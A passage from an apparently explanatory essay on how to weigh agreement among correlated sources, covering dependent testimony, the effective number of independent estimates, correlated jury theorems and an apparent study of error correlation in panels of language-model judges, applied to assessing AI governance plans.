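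Suppose instead that Alice and Bob each have some evidence of their own as well. Alice's is worth 2 to 1, so with the report she stands at 6 to 1. Bob's is worth 1.5 to 1, so he stands at 4.5 to 1. Multiplying their odds gives 27 to 1, or 96%, which counts the report twice. Dividing by the report's 3 to 1 gives the correct answer, 9 to 1, or 90%. In general,

combined odds = (Alice's odds × Bob's odds) ÷ (odds from what they share)

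They also share the odds they started from. If both had started at 2 to 1 because of a common assumption about AI progress, Bob would have to divide by those odds too.

Bob can do this division only if he knows what Alice based her opinion on. If she tells him only "86%", he doesn't know how much of it came from the report. An AI plan that gives its evidence is therefore easier to combine with others than one that gives only its conclusion.

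### Does a follower add anything?

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice should choose between experts who disagree, and whether she should side with the larger number. He doubts that she should, and gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. To state his argument, let H be the claim, X the event that the guru believes it, and Y the event that a follower believes it.

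1. A reader who learns of an opinion should revise her belief in H by its likelihood ratio. For the leader alone, this is P(X | H) / P(X | not H).
2. For the leader and follower together, it is the leader's ratio multiplied by P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H).
3. A blind follower believes H whenever the leader does, whether or not H is true. Both probabilities in the follower's factor are therefore 1.
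4. The factor is 1, so the follower's agreement leaves the reader where the leader's opinion put her.

A blind follower always gives the same answer as the leader, and so is as reliable as the leader but adds no evidence. Goldman therefore rejects the idea that every reliable person who agrees adds some weight. If each person is right with probability 0.6, a leader and eight blind followers together have a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and two independent people on the other side have 2.25, so the two should outweigh the nine.

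The argument doesn't require the follower to agree every time. If she adopts the leader's view 80% of the time when it is right and 80% when it is wrong, the factor is 0.8/0.8, which is still 1. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. In Barnett's example, Chad copies Beth's answer in a logic exam unless he rolls a six, in which case he writes the opposite. If Beth is reliable, Chad is right more often than wrong and sometimes disagrees with her, yet his answer gives no further evidence to anyone who has seen hers. So Plan A's many departures from MIRI do not by themselves prove that it is independent of MIRI where they agree.

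Coady, in *When experts disagree* (2006), replies that Goldman relies on a "non-independence principle" that is not true in general. He holds that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption and that Goldman's examples do not make it plausible. He thinks this matters for rumours as well as for experts. Steps 1 and 2 are ordinary probability, so the weak point is step 3, because many real followers are not like the follower it describes. For example, people who pass on a rumour may have heard several others that week and repeated only the ones that seemed plausible.

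The philosopher Jennifer Lackey, whose 2013 argument Barnett reconstructs, makes a similar point about people who use their own judgment when they rely on others. She calls this autonomous dependence and contrasts it with merely parroting others. A student who copies an answer gives you more reason to trust it if he checks it first, or if he only makes sure that the person he copies from is good at logic.

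Goldman accepts part of this. He says a follower adds evidence if she is more likely to agree when the leader is right than when the leader is wrong. Saying that she would have noticed an error implies at least this much. Goldman adds that she can meet this condition even if she starts from the leader's view, for instance by looking for objections the leader never considered. The table shows what different second authors add to a first author who is right 60% of the time, for a reader who starts at even odds. The example of a checker who catches half of all mistakes comes from Barnett.

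| Second author | Agrees if the first is right | Agrees if the first is wrong | Factor added | Reader's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind follower | 100% | 100% | 1 | 60% |
| Copier with a die | 83% | 83% | 1 | 60% |
| Careless checker | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 64% |
| Independent author, p = 0.6 | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 69% |
| Checker who catches half of all mistakes | 100% | 50% | 2 | 75% |

The checker in the last row adds more than the independent author, even though she began from someone else's conclusion, because checking an answer can be easier than finding one. When the first author is right, the checker always agrees, while the independent author agrees only 60% of the time. The checker is also slightly more likely to agree when the first author is wrong, at 50% compared with 40%.

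The relevant errors are those that would exist if the claim were false. Suppose that if verification is impossible, there is a 70% chance that the assumption about computing power is to blame and a 30% chance that someone miscounted the chips. A reviewer who shares the assumption and catches half of all miscounts will detect the failure only 15% of the time. Her agreement multiplies the odds that verification is possible by 1/0.85, or about 1.18, which raises the reader's confidence from 60% to 64%. Even a very careful reviewer may add little, because she shares the assumption that is the most likely source of error.

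A follower who checks only the leader's general reliability adds evidence just once. Barnett argues that if you already know Chad has vetted Beth and found her trustworthy, learning that he copied her exam answer gives you no further evidence. The evidence is his good opinion of her, which you would have even if he had missed the exam. Similarly, if a senator endorses ten of MIRI's proposals because she trusts its judgment, the ten endorsements count as one endorsement of MIRI.

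Lackey goes further and rejects the principle that a wholly dependent opinion adds nothing. She can explain why a blind copier's opinion adds nothing without that principle, since he forms his beliefs irrationally and is not the equal of the person he copies. Barnett's chicken-sexers are a good answer to this, because they are all rational and equally reliable and none copies anyone, yet the opinions of a million of them are worth no more than the opinion of one. He proposes asking how certain you could have been, before hearing two people's answers, that they would agree. If you could have been completely certain, the second answer adds nothing.

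The test is harder to apply when agreement was likely but not certain. The reader then has to ask, as Goldman does, how much less likely agreement would have been if the claim were false.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested that a novice may treat experts as independent unless she has reason to think otherwise. Goldman replies in a footnote that people in the same field are very commonly influenced by the same third person or group. This seems right for AI safety, where the people who wrote the main plans read and cite one another. A reader who knows nothing else about two plans should expect some dependence between them.

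### When dependent evidence is stronger

The checker who outperforms the independent author is one exception to the rule that dependence weakens evidence. Philosophers of science have found others while testing the variety-of-evidence thesis, which holds that more varied evidence supports a claim more strongly, other things being equal. According to the thesis, two positive results from different instruments should be stronger evidence than two from the same instrument.

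Bovens and Hartmann built a model in which this is sometimes false. Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, sets it out. A source is either reliable, in which case it is always right, or unreliable, in which case it gives answers at random and says yes with some fixed probability, whatever the truth. Nobody knows in advance which type it is. Let s be the probability that a source is reliable, and a the probability that an unreliable source says yes. Two yeses then have these likelihood ratios:

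One source tested twice: 1 + r/a²

Two independent sources tested once each: (1 + r/a)²

where r = s/(1 − s), the odds that a source is reliable. Comparing the two, one source gives stronger evidence whenever r < 1 − 2a. This requires both s and a to be below one half.

For example, suppose s and a are both 0.2. Two yeses from one source raise a reader's confidence from 50% to 88%, while one yes from each of two sources raises it to 84%. An unreliable source would say yes twice only 4% of the time, so the repeated yes raises the chance that this source is reliable from 20% to 76%. If s is 0.5 instead, the reader already trusts her sources fairly well, and two sources raise her confidence slightly more than one does, to 97% rather than 96%.

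The result depends on how unreliable sources behave. Claveau objected that a bad instrument is more likely to give the same reading whatever it measures than to give random readings. In his model, repeating a test on one source gives no information about whether the source works, and two independent sources always give stronger evidence than one. With the same figures of 0.2, a second yes from the same source leaves the reader at 69%, while a yes from a second source still takes her to 84%. Osimani and Landes let reliable sources make occasional mistakes and let unreliable ones favour yes, as a study might when its sponsor wants a positive result. In their model, one source is again sometimes better than two.

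Claveau also considered partly dependent sources, such as two instruments with a component in common. He found that making them more independent sometimes reduced the support they gave, even though fully independent sources always did better than a single source. But Landes shows that Claveau's measure of partial independence is inconsistent, and with a simpler measure these extra exceptions disappear from all three models. The exceptions that Bovens and Hartmann found remain, and Landes does not claim to have vindicated the thesis.

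These exceptions apply only if the reader doubts the source's reliability, an unreliable source could easily have given a negative report, and the two reports come from separate tests that could have had different results. Engineering trials of verification could meet all three conditions. Suppose researchers have a doubtful new method for telling from outside whether a data centre is training a model. Two correct answers from that method in blind trials could be better evidence that such monitoring is possible than one correct answer from each of two doubtful methods.

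Published plans rarely meet these conditions. Two plans that cite the same report are not two separate tests of it. An organisation that would recommend slowing AI down whatever it found is like Claveau's stuck instrument, so its tenth paper recommending a slowdown adds no evidence to its first.

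## Computing the effective number of independent plans

A plan that shares causes with earlier plans usually adds some information, but less than an independent plan would. The effective number is the number of independent plans whose average would be as precise as the average of the correlated plans a reader has.

### The variance of an average

Suppose n authors each estimate how many years of serious effort rival states would need before they could verify limits on AI. Each estimate is the true number plus an error. The errors average zero over many questions, each has variance σ² (the average squared error), and any two have correlation ρ.

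The variance of a sum is the variance of each term plus the covariance of every ordered pair of terms. Here there are n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². The average is the sum divided by n, so its variance is the variance of the sum divided by n²:

Var(average) = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

The average of m independent estimates has a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number:

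m = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The effective number is n when ρ = 0 and 1 when ρ = 1. For nine sources with a correlation of 0.4, it is 9/4.2, or about 2.1.

Rearranging the variance shows why more sources stop helping:

Var(average) = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n

The first term, ρσ², comes from errors the authors share, such as the effect of a bad sales estimate they all used, and averaging does not reduce it. The second comes from their private errors, which cancel one another as n grows. Since 1/ρ independent sources would also give a variance of ρσ², the effective number approaches 1/ρ as sources are added and never exceeds it.

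| Error correlation ρ | 2 sources | 5 sources | 9 sources | 100 sources | Ceiling (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

At ρ = 0.2, the first five sources are worth 2.8 independent ones, and the next 95 add only 2 more.

The same formula works for yes-or-no judgments if you score a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Each score has a variance of p(1 − p), and the average score is the share of sources that are right. For nine sources at p = 0.6, a correlation of 0.4 raises the standard deviation of that share from 16 to 33 percentage points, about the same as with two independent sources.

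Statisticians call the factor 1 + (n − 1)ρ the design effect. Leslie Kish described it in his 1965 textbook *Survey Sampling* for surveys that interview people in clusters. Suppose a pollster interviews ten people in each of 100 villages, and the answers of people in the same village have a correlation of 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45, so the 1,000 interviews are as precise as about 690 interviews with people picked separately from the whole country.

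### How low the ceiling is

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, apply the idea to people and models that give estimates to a decision-maker. They focus on errors that follow a joint normal distribution, which they think should often be a reasonable approximation. Under this assumption, a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and they describe the upper bounds on the set's precision as "remarkably low".

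For example, suppose each author's estimate of the years needed for verification is typically off by four years. The average of a thousand independent estimates would be off by about seven weeks. If the errors were correlated at ρ = 0.5, the average of ten estimates would be off by 3.0 years and the average of a thousand by 2.8.

Clemen and Winkler also ask how much such information is worth to a decision-maker. The value of each further source can fall rapidly, and the total value can level off well below that of knowing the true answer. Suppose a government must decide whether to adopt a policy that is as likely to do harm as good, and its uncertainty about the net benefit equals the uncertainty in any one adviser's estimate. If the net benefit and the advisers' errors are normally distributed, one adviser brings 71% of the gain that knowing the true answer would bring. Nine independent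 advisers bring 95%. Nine advisers with an error correlation of 0.5 bring 80%, and adding more advisers with the same correlation cannot raise this above 82%.

The ceiling assumes that ρ stays the same as the group grows. It disappears if the average correlation falls towards zero, but that is difficult to arrange. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) ran teams of up to 30 copies of a language model on hard arithmetic problems. When the copies read one another's answers, the effective number of different answers levelled off at about 1.8. When each copy reviewed only its own earlier answer, the number reached about 6 at 30 copies and was still growing. But the added variety was mostly different wrong answers. Measured by which copies were right and which were wrong, the effective number hit a fixed ceiling in every condition. Of the changes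 the researchers tried, only mixing different models lowered the correlation enough to help. Similarly, more plans from one circle of authors would raise n without lowering ρ.

### Sources that are not equally correlated

Published plans tend to come in clusters, so a single ρ for every pair is unrealistic. But if the sources are equally accurate and a reader weights them equally, the formula is still exact when ρ is the mean correlation over all pairs. This is because the variance of a simple average depends on the correlations only through their sum.

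Suppose eight plans come from three groups of four, three and one, and their errors have a correlation of 0.6 within a group and 0.2 between groups. Of the 28 pairs of plans, 9 are within a group and 19 are between groups. The mean correlation is (9 × 0.6 + 19 × 0.2)/28 = 0.33, so the effective number of independent plans is 8/(1 + 7 × 0.33), or about 2.4.

Equal weights give the group of four half of the total influence, although its members largely repeat one another. A reader can do better by giving the lone outsider more weight. Clemen and Winkler (1986) give the general formula, which uses the matrix Σ of the variances and covariances of the sources' errors. The best weights are proportional to the row sums of the inverse matrix, Σ⁻¹. If the sources have the same variance σ², the effective number is σ² times the sum of the entries of Σ⁻¹.

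With tidy groups like these, one can get the same answer without inverting a matrix:

1. Set σ² to 1. All eight sources share an error with variance 0.2, since any two of them have a covariance of at least that much. Set it aside for now.
2. Each source has a variance of 0.8 left, and two sources in the same group still have a covariance of 0.4.
3. The average of a group of k sources then has a variance of (0.8 + 0.4(k − 1))/k. This is 0.5 for the group of four, 0.533 for the group of three and 0.8 for the single source.
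4. What remains is independent between groups, so the best weights are proportional to one over each variance, which gives 2, 1.875 and 1.25. These add up to 5.125.
5. The weighted average has a variance of 1/5.125, or 0.195. Adding back the shared 0.2 gives 0.395, and the effective number is 1/0.395, or about 2.5.

The outsider gets 24% of the weight instead of 12.5%, and each member of the largest group gets about 10%. These weights raise the effective number only from 2.4 to 2.5. Keeping just one plan from each group would give 2.1, so the other five plans together add about 0.4. No number of additional plans from the same three groups could raise the effective number past 3. One plan from a fourth group would raise it from 2.5 to 2.8, while a fifth plan from the largest group would add only about 0.02.

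The eigenvalue version divides n by λmax, the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, which measures how much of the sources' total variation follows a single common pattern. λmax is 1 if the sources are all independent and n if they always err together, so n/λmax runs from n down to 1. If every pair has the same correlation, λmax is 1 + (n − 1)ρ and the result matches Kish's formula. In the example with eight plans, λmax is 3.37 and the effective number is again about 2.4.

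The eigenvalue version can mislead when one tight cluster sits among independent sources. If four plans are exact copies of one another and four others are fully independent, the reader has five separate judgments, and the best weights give an effective number of 5. Equal weights give 3.2. The eigenvalue version gives only 2, because it depends on the size of the largest cluster and not on the variety outside it. Since AI plans probably come in clusters, it could make their agreement look weaker than it is.

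The best weights also have a weakness, because they require accurate correlations. Suppose source A has an error variance of 1, source B has an error variance of 4, and their errors have a correlation of 0.6. The best weights are then 108% on A and −8% on B. The weight on B is negative because B tends to miss in the same direction as A but by more, so the gap between them shows which way A probably missed. If the correlation is really 0.4, however, the best weights are 94% and 6%, and a reader who guessed 0.6 would give B a negative weight when it should have a positive one.

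*Combining Forecasts* notes that such formulas are optimal only for someone who knows the variances and covariances, which in practice people have to estimate from earlier forecasts. Clemen (1989), reviewing two decades of research, found that simple averaging often improves accuracy dramatically. Nobody has a record of earlier forecasts from which to estimate the correlations between AI plans. It therefore seems sensible to group the plans, give plans within a group equal weight, and distrust any calculation that gives a plan negative weight.

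### Nine language models, about two votes

Developers often use language models to grade other models' output, and some use panels of models in the hope that their mistakes will cancel out. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how independent one such panel was. It had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct.

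Kohli recorded which items each model got wrong, then calculated the correlation between the errors of each of the 36 pairs of models. The correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, with a mean of 0.39. Kish's formula gives an effective number of 2.18, with a 95% interval from 2.07 to 2.31, and the eigenvalue version gives 2.16.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time. To estimate how well independent judges would have done, Kohli simulated nine models that had the same error patterns as the real ones on easy, medium and hard items but made their errors independently. The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time. The real panel beat its average member (about 68%) but was only 0.2 points ahead of its best, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. For six of the nine models, removing that model alone would have made the majority vote more accurate.

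All nine models gave the same answer on 319 items, and on those they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right on about 99.98% of such items. Two independent judges who are each right 68% of the time, and who are equally likely to pick either wrong answer, would be right about 90% of the time when they agree. So the unanimous vote of the nine was about as reliable as the agreement of two independent judges. This close match with the effective number is partly luck, because that number describes the precision of an average and can misstate the weight of a unanimous vote.

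Shared item difficulty accounts for little of the correlation between the models' errors. When Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items of similar difficulty, the mean correlation fell to 0.06. However, Kohli measured difficulty by how much the human annotators disagreed, and items could be hard for language models in ways that did not make the annotators disagree.

The result held when Kohli changed the wording of the prompt, the order of the answers and the randomness of the models' output. Asking the models to reason step by step made them less independent, lowering the effective number to 1.94. On two other sets of sentence puzzles and a test of which of two responses is better, the effective number was between 2.0 and 2.5, and the best single model beat the panel on all three.

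Models from rival companies were almost as correlated as models from the same company, at 0.39 compared with about 0.44. The three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies, and the closest was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best model from each family, the effective number fell to 1.93, partly because there were seven judges instead of nine and partly because the best models tended to fail on the same items.

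These figures are not estimates for people who write AI plans, because language models learn from overlapping text by similar methods and so share more common causes than people do. Kohli estimates an effective number of 4.0 to 5.8 for panels of ten human annotators, about twice the models' figure. But that comparison favors the humans, because the annotators' most common answer defines what is correct, so a mistake that most of them share is not counted. Kohli also drew each panel's labels at random from the pool of 100, which mixes any like-minded groups among the annotators. A panel from just one such group could be much less independent.

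The annotators also differ from people who write AI plans, since they labelled short sentences and had no literature to read first. The value of ρ for plans could be higher or lower than 0.39, and a reader has to estimate it from other evidence, such as the texts and their authors' track records. The study does give a reason to distrust the common argument that sources are independent because they belong to rival organisations. It also shows that measuring ρ directly takes many questions with known answers. Kohli had 1,000, while the working claim about verification is a single question that events have not yet settled.

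### What one more source adds

Someone who has already read nine plans may wonder whether to look for a tenth, and where. Suppose the nine have a mean correlation of 0.39, like Kohli's models, and therefore an effective number of 2.18. If the tenth is of the same kind, the increase in the effective number is

(1 − ρ) / {[1 + (n − 1)ρ][1 + nρ]}

which at n = 9 is about 0.03. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, discuss the same question about an extra expert whose views correlate with those of the existing ones. The answer that follows from Clemen and Winkler's formula, which they call surprising, is "usually very little".

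If the tenth source is independent of the other nine and equally accurate, it raises the effective number by a full 1, from 2.18 to 3.18, because the precisions (one over the variance) of independent sources add. To get this benefit, the reader has to give the tenth source 31% of the weight. If she averages all ten equally, the tenth gets only 10% of the weight, and the effective number rises only to about 2.6.

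An independent source can be much less accurate than the first nine and still be useful. If its error variance is five times theirs, which makes its typical error a little over twice as large, it adds 0.2 to the effective number of plans. Another accurate source of the same kind as the first nine would add about a sixth of that. For example, an engineer who runs data centres but has never studied arms control might be a rather poor judge of whether states could verify a limit on AI. Her opinion could still add more than a tenth careful paper by someone who has read the other nine, as long as her errors are independent of the errors in those papers. It adds the same precision whether or not she agrees with the nine.

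Most new sources fall between these extremes. If a new source is as accurate as the others and has correlation r with each of them, it adds (1 − rE)²/(1 − r²E) to the effective number E. The results for E = 2.18 are as follows.

| Newcomer's correlation with each of the nine | Added to the effective number |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.63 |
| 0.2 | 0.35 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 |
| 0.39 | 0.03 |

A correlation of only 0.1 with the existing group removes over a third of the newcomer's value. An author who has met none of the others but has read the same two or three influential reports may already have a correlation well down this table.

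How much accuracy to give up for independence depends on the size of the group. *Optimal Forecasting Groups* analyses forecasters who come in types, with errors that covary more within a type than between types. The most accurate type should be in the majority in a small group, but the type whose members' errors covary least should dominate a large one. So someone who has read only one or two plans should probably choose the next one for its quality. After nine similar plans, it makes more sense to choose for independence.

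### What correlation does to a majority

The effective number measures the precision of an average, and the jury theorem is about whether the majority is right. In 1992 the political scientist Krishna Ladha connected the two by proving that the theorem does not require independence. It is enough for the average correlation between votes to be sufficiently low. Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, state his result as a lower bound:

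P(majority right) ≥ d² / (σ² + d²)

Here d is the expected number of correct votes minus half the number of voters, and σ² is now the variance of the number of correct votes. If all voters have the same competence p, dividing the top and bottom by n² turns this into

P(majority right) ≥ (p − ½)² / [(p − ½)² + p(1 − p)/m]

where m is the effective number. The size of the group and the correlation affect this bound only through m. If the average correlation falls to zero as the group grows, then m grows without limit and the bound approaches 1, as in Condorcet's theorem. If the correlation stays at some fixed level, m stops at 1/ρ and the bound stops short of 1.

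*Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) extends this reasoning beyond majority votes to averages of numerical estimates and choices among many options. In each case, a large group reaches the right answer if the average covariance becomes small as the group grows. Pivato shows that voters connected by a social network can meet this condition, provided the network is not too richly connected. That requirement is a problem for a field as small as AI safety, where most people who write major plans probably know one another's work.

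Ladha's bound guarantees little for groups of realistic size. At p = 0.75, it guarantees that the majority is right at least 97% of the time if the effective number m is 100, 75% if m is 9, and 42% if m is 2.18. The true figure can be far above the bound, since nine independent voters at p = 0.75 are right 95% of the time. Rearranging the formula shows that it guarantees that the majority is more accurate than a single voter only if m is greater than p²/(p − ½)², which is 9 at p = 0.75 and 36 at p = 0.6. At p = 0.6, the average correlation would have to be below 0.03. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a majority can be more accurate than its members without meeting it.

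The bound is loose because it uses only pairwise correlations, and the same pairwise correlations can arise in very different ways. In an extreme example from Arrhenius and Markström, exactly a bare majority is right every time, and each bare majority is equally likely. The group then never makes a mistake, yet the bound falls to zero as the group grows.

Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, warns more generally that competences and pairwise correlations do not fully determine how a group of more than two will vote. For two voters, p and ρ determine the probability of every pattern of right and wrong votes, as in the formulas for both being right and both being wrong. Three voters can produce eight patterns, but their competences, the three pairwise correlations and the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1 supply only seven equations,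 so one quantity remains free. With nine voters there are 512 patterns and 46 equations.

Kaniovski calculates how much this freedom matters for three voters with p = 0.75 and ρ = 0.2. If they were independent, their majority would be right 84% of the time. With the correlation, it can be right anywhere from 70% to 90% of the time. These are the two extreme cases:

| Voters who are right | Independent | ρ = 0.2, worst case | ρ = 0.2, best case |
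|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 42% | 55% | 45% |
| Exactly two | 42% | 15% | 45% |
| Exactly one | 14% | 30% | 0% |
| None | 2% | 0% | 10% |
| Majority right | 84% | 70% | 90% |

In both correlated cases, each voter is right 75% of the time, each pair of voters has a correlation of 0.2, and the effective number is 2.1. In the best case, the correlation makes the majority more accurate than a majority of independent voters would be, because the wrong votes are concentrated in the 10% of cases where everyone is wrong and rarely tip the majority in the others.

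Kaniovski's two theorems fill in the missing information in different ways. The first assumes that the votes have no correlations beyond the pairwise ones. Positive correlation then always makes the majority vote of competent voters less accurate, and enlarging the group can reduce accuracy until the group passes a certain size. For example, with three voters at p = 0.6 and ρ = 0.4, the majority is right 59% of the time, slightly less often than a single voter. The second theorem uses a distribution close to the independent one, under which correlation has no effect on how often the majority is right. Neither assumption is obviously better for a group of AI plans.

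If the correlations are also unknown, the range widens. Zaigraev and Kaniovski (2009), in *Bounds on the Competence of a Homogeneous Jury*, find that a large group of not very competent voters can be less reliable than a coin toss in the worst case and may still fall short of certainty in the best case.

Kaniovski's two extreme cases differ even more when the voters are unanimous, which is the situation a reader of AI plans usually faces. In the worst case for the majority, the three voters are never all wrong, so a unanimous verdict is always right. In the best case, they are all right 45% of the time and all wrong 10% of the time, so unanimity has a likelihood ratio of only 4.5, compared with 27 for three independent voters.

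## The ceiling on what agreement can prove

Averaging cannot remove an error that all the sources share, and voting on a yes-or-no question has a similar limit. If everyone judges from the same evidence, a larger group is better at interpreting that evidence, but it cannot discover that the evidence is misleading.

### Jurors who share their evidence

Condorcet's theorem implies that a large enough jury is almost never wrong. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, find this hard to believe. Suppose the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime, and the jurors can think of no explanation except that the person was there. A thousand jurors would make the same mistake as twelve. Condorcet's theorem would apply if each juror had found a separate clue, but the law allows jurors to use only the evidence presented in court,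 and adding jurors doesn't add to that evidence.

To separate the quality of the evidence from the quality of the jurors, Dietrich and List imagine an ideal observer, who does not know the truth but interprets any body of evidence as well as anyone could. Evidence is misleading if it would lead the ideal observer to the wrong verdict. They redefine a juror's competence as her chance of reaching the ideal observer's verdict, which may be wrong. They assume that this chance is above one half and that jurors interpret the evidence independently.

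Suppose the evidence points to the truth in 80% of cases, and each juror interprets it as the ideal observer would 70% of the time. A juror is right if the evidence is sound and she interprets it correctly (56% of the time) or if it is misleading and she misinterprets it (6%), for a total of 62%. A majority of three is right 67% of the time and a majority of nine 74%. As the jury grows, its majority almost always agrees with the ideal observer, so its accuracy approaches 80% but never exceeds it.

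In many earlier models of dependent voting, such as those with opinion leaders, dependence slowed the approach to Condorcet's limit of 1 but did not lower the limit, as long as the votes were not too highly correlated. Here it lowers the limit itself. In the example, if a defendant is guilty and the first ten jurors vote to acquit, the evidence is almost certainly misleading, and the chance that the eleventh also votes to acquit rises from 38% to 70%.

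The same limit applies to what a unanimous verdict can prove. Let t₁ be the probability that the evidence points to yes when yes is correct, and t₀ the probability that it points to no when no is correct. Let s be the probability that a juror interprets it correctly, and let L = (s/(1 − s))ⁿ. By Dietrich and List's theorem, the likelihood ratio of a unanimous yes from n jurors is

[t₁L + (1 − t₁)] / [(1 − t₀)L + t₀]

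As n grows, L also grows, and the ratio approaches t₁/(1 − t₀). This limit is the likelihood ratio of the ideal observer's verdict, and it does not depend on the number of jurors or their skill.

In the example, t₁ and t₀ are both 0.8, so the limit is 4. Nine unanimous jurors already reach 3.99, which takes a reader from even odds to 80%. Nine independent sources, each right 62% of the time, would have a ratio of 82 and take the same reader to about 99%. This jury can never justify a conviction in a court that starts from even odds and convicts only at 95% confidence. Dietrich and List write that in such a case even a unanimous vote by ten million jurors would be insufficient.

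The margin of the vote also stops mattering in a large jury. If jurors interpret the evidence correctly 70% of the time, a vote of 700 to 300 for guilt leaves almost no doubt about which way the evidence points. A vote of 1,000 to 0 could add nothing, although under Condorcet's assumptions it would be much stronger evidence of guilt.

The ceiling can differ depending on whether experts agree on yes or no. Suppose the published research on verifying AI limits would look encouraging 90% of the time if verification were possible and 30% of the time if it were not, perhaps because few people publish discouraging results. Experts who read it and say yes can then raise a reader's confidence that verification is possible from 50% to at most 75%, however many of them there are. If they all said no, they could lower it to 12.5%, because the research would rarely look discouraging if verification were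 possible.

In this model the votes depend on the truth only through the evidence. A reader who had examined all the evidence and interpreted it perfectly would therefore learn nothing from the vote. A real reader can use the vote to check her interpretation but not the evidence itself, as with the two friends who read one weather report.

### Why competence and independence conflict

Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, objects that a simple defence of the theorem relies on two different kinds of probability. The defence holds that judges are competent because they are right in most criminal cases. It also holds that their votes are independent because, once the details of a case are fixed, including the evidence and the deliberation, nothing is left that could link one vote to another. The claim about competence concerns a case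 picked at random from many, while the claim about independence concerns one particular case.

For a case picked at random, the judges' votes are not independent, because any misleading evidence affects all of them. Independence is plausible for a particular case, but then nobody can tell whether the judges are competent on it. Suppose the evidence would lead 90% of judges to convict. Each judge then has a 90% chance of being right if the defendant is guilty and a 10% chance if he is innocent. To find out which, you would already have to know whether he is guilty, which is the question the judges were meant to answer.

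A reader of AI plans is in the same position. If she sees that the argument for verification persuades nearly everyone who studies it, she can conclude that their competence on this question is either very high or very low. A good record on other questions would make high competence more likely, but this question could still be an exception.

### Larger groups improve, but not to certainty

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, prove a jury theorem that avoids this conflict. They hold all the common causes fixed, so that independence is plausible, and let competence vary with the circumstances. Competence can fall below one half in some circumstances, as long as it exceeds one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. For example, it must be 0.7 at least as often as it is 0.3.

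This condition is there because a group gains as much accuracy in one of these cases as it loses in the other. Growing from one person to three raises a group's accuracy from 70% to 78.4% at a competence of 0.7 and lowers it from 30% to 21.6% at a competence of 0.3. If the favourable case is at least as common, growth does no harm on average and usually helps.

Under what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the Competence-Sensitive Jury Theorem, the probability that a group's majority is right approaches a limit as the group grows. That limit is the probability that the circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they are neutral. In neutral circumstances each person is right exactly half the time, so the majority is too.

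Suppose each person is right 70% of the time on 60% of questions, 50% of the time on 20% of questions and 30% of the time on the remaining 20%. One person is then right 58% of the time overall. The majority view in a group of nine is right 66% of the time, and this approaches 70% as the group grows.

The condition on competence is necessary. Suppose that on 60% of questions each person is right 90% of the time, and on the rest only 40% of the time. Competence is often 0.4 but never 0.6, so the condition fails. One person is right 70% of the time overall, and a majority of three is right 72% of the time. But a majority of nine is right only 71% of the time, and a majority of a very large group only 60%. When each member is slightly more likely to be wrong than right, the majority of a large group is almost certain to be wrong. Experts who are excellent on most questions and slightly biased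 toward the wrong answer on many others could form a group that does worse than one of its members.

In Condorcet's model, deliberation and education add little, because the majority of a large crowd is almost certain to be right without them. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's model, they can make favourable circumstances more common, which raises the limit on how likely the majority is to be right.

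A related result applies when a reader knows too little about the sources to tell them apart. The sources are then interchangeable, meaning that her probability for any pattern of right and wrong answers depends only on how many are right. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that if a group of interchangeable sources could go on growing forever, its members would behave as if chance had first picked a competence for the question and each had then judged independently with that competence. Krishna Ladha used this theorem in 1993 to show that a majority of dependent voters can still be more accurate than any one of them. Dietrich and Spiekermann prove a simpler and more general version, in which a larger group is more reliable but never infallible. That reliability describes what the observer knows about the group rather than the group itself.

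De Finetti's theorem also gives a simple formula for the weight of a unanimous vote. If chance picks the competence p for each question, and does so in the same way whether the claim is true or false, the likelihood ratio of n unanimous sources is

(average of pⁿ) / (average of (1 − p)ⁿ)

When p is always the same, this is Condorcet's (p/(1 − p))ⁿ. When p varies, the result depends on how it varies.

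### When unanimity is suspicious

In the common-source model, there is a probability c that all the sources repeat a single judgment, which is right with probability p. Otherwise they judge independently, each with the same p. The sources can then all be right in two ways and all be wrong in two ways, so the likelihood ratio is

[cp + (1 − c)pⁿ] / [c(1 − p) + (1 − c)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Two sources are both right with probability p² + cp(1 − p), so the error correlation ρ equals c.

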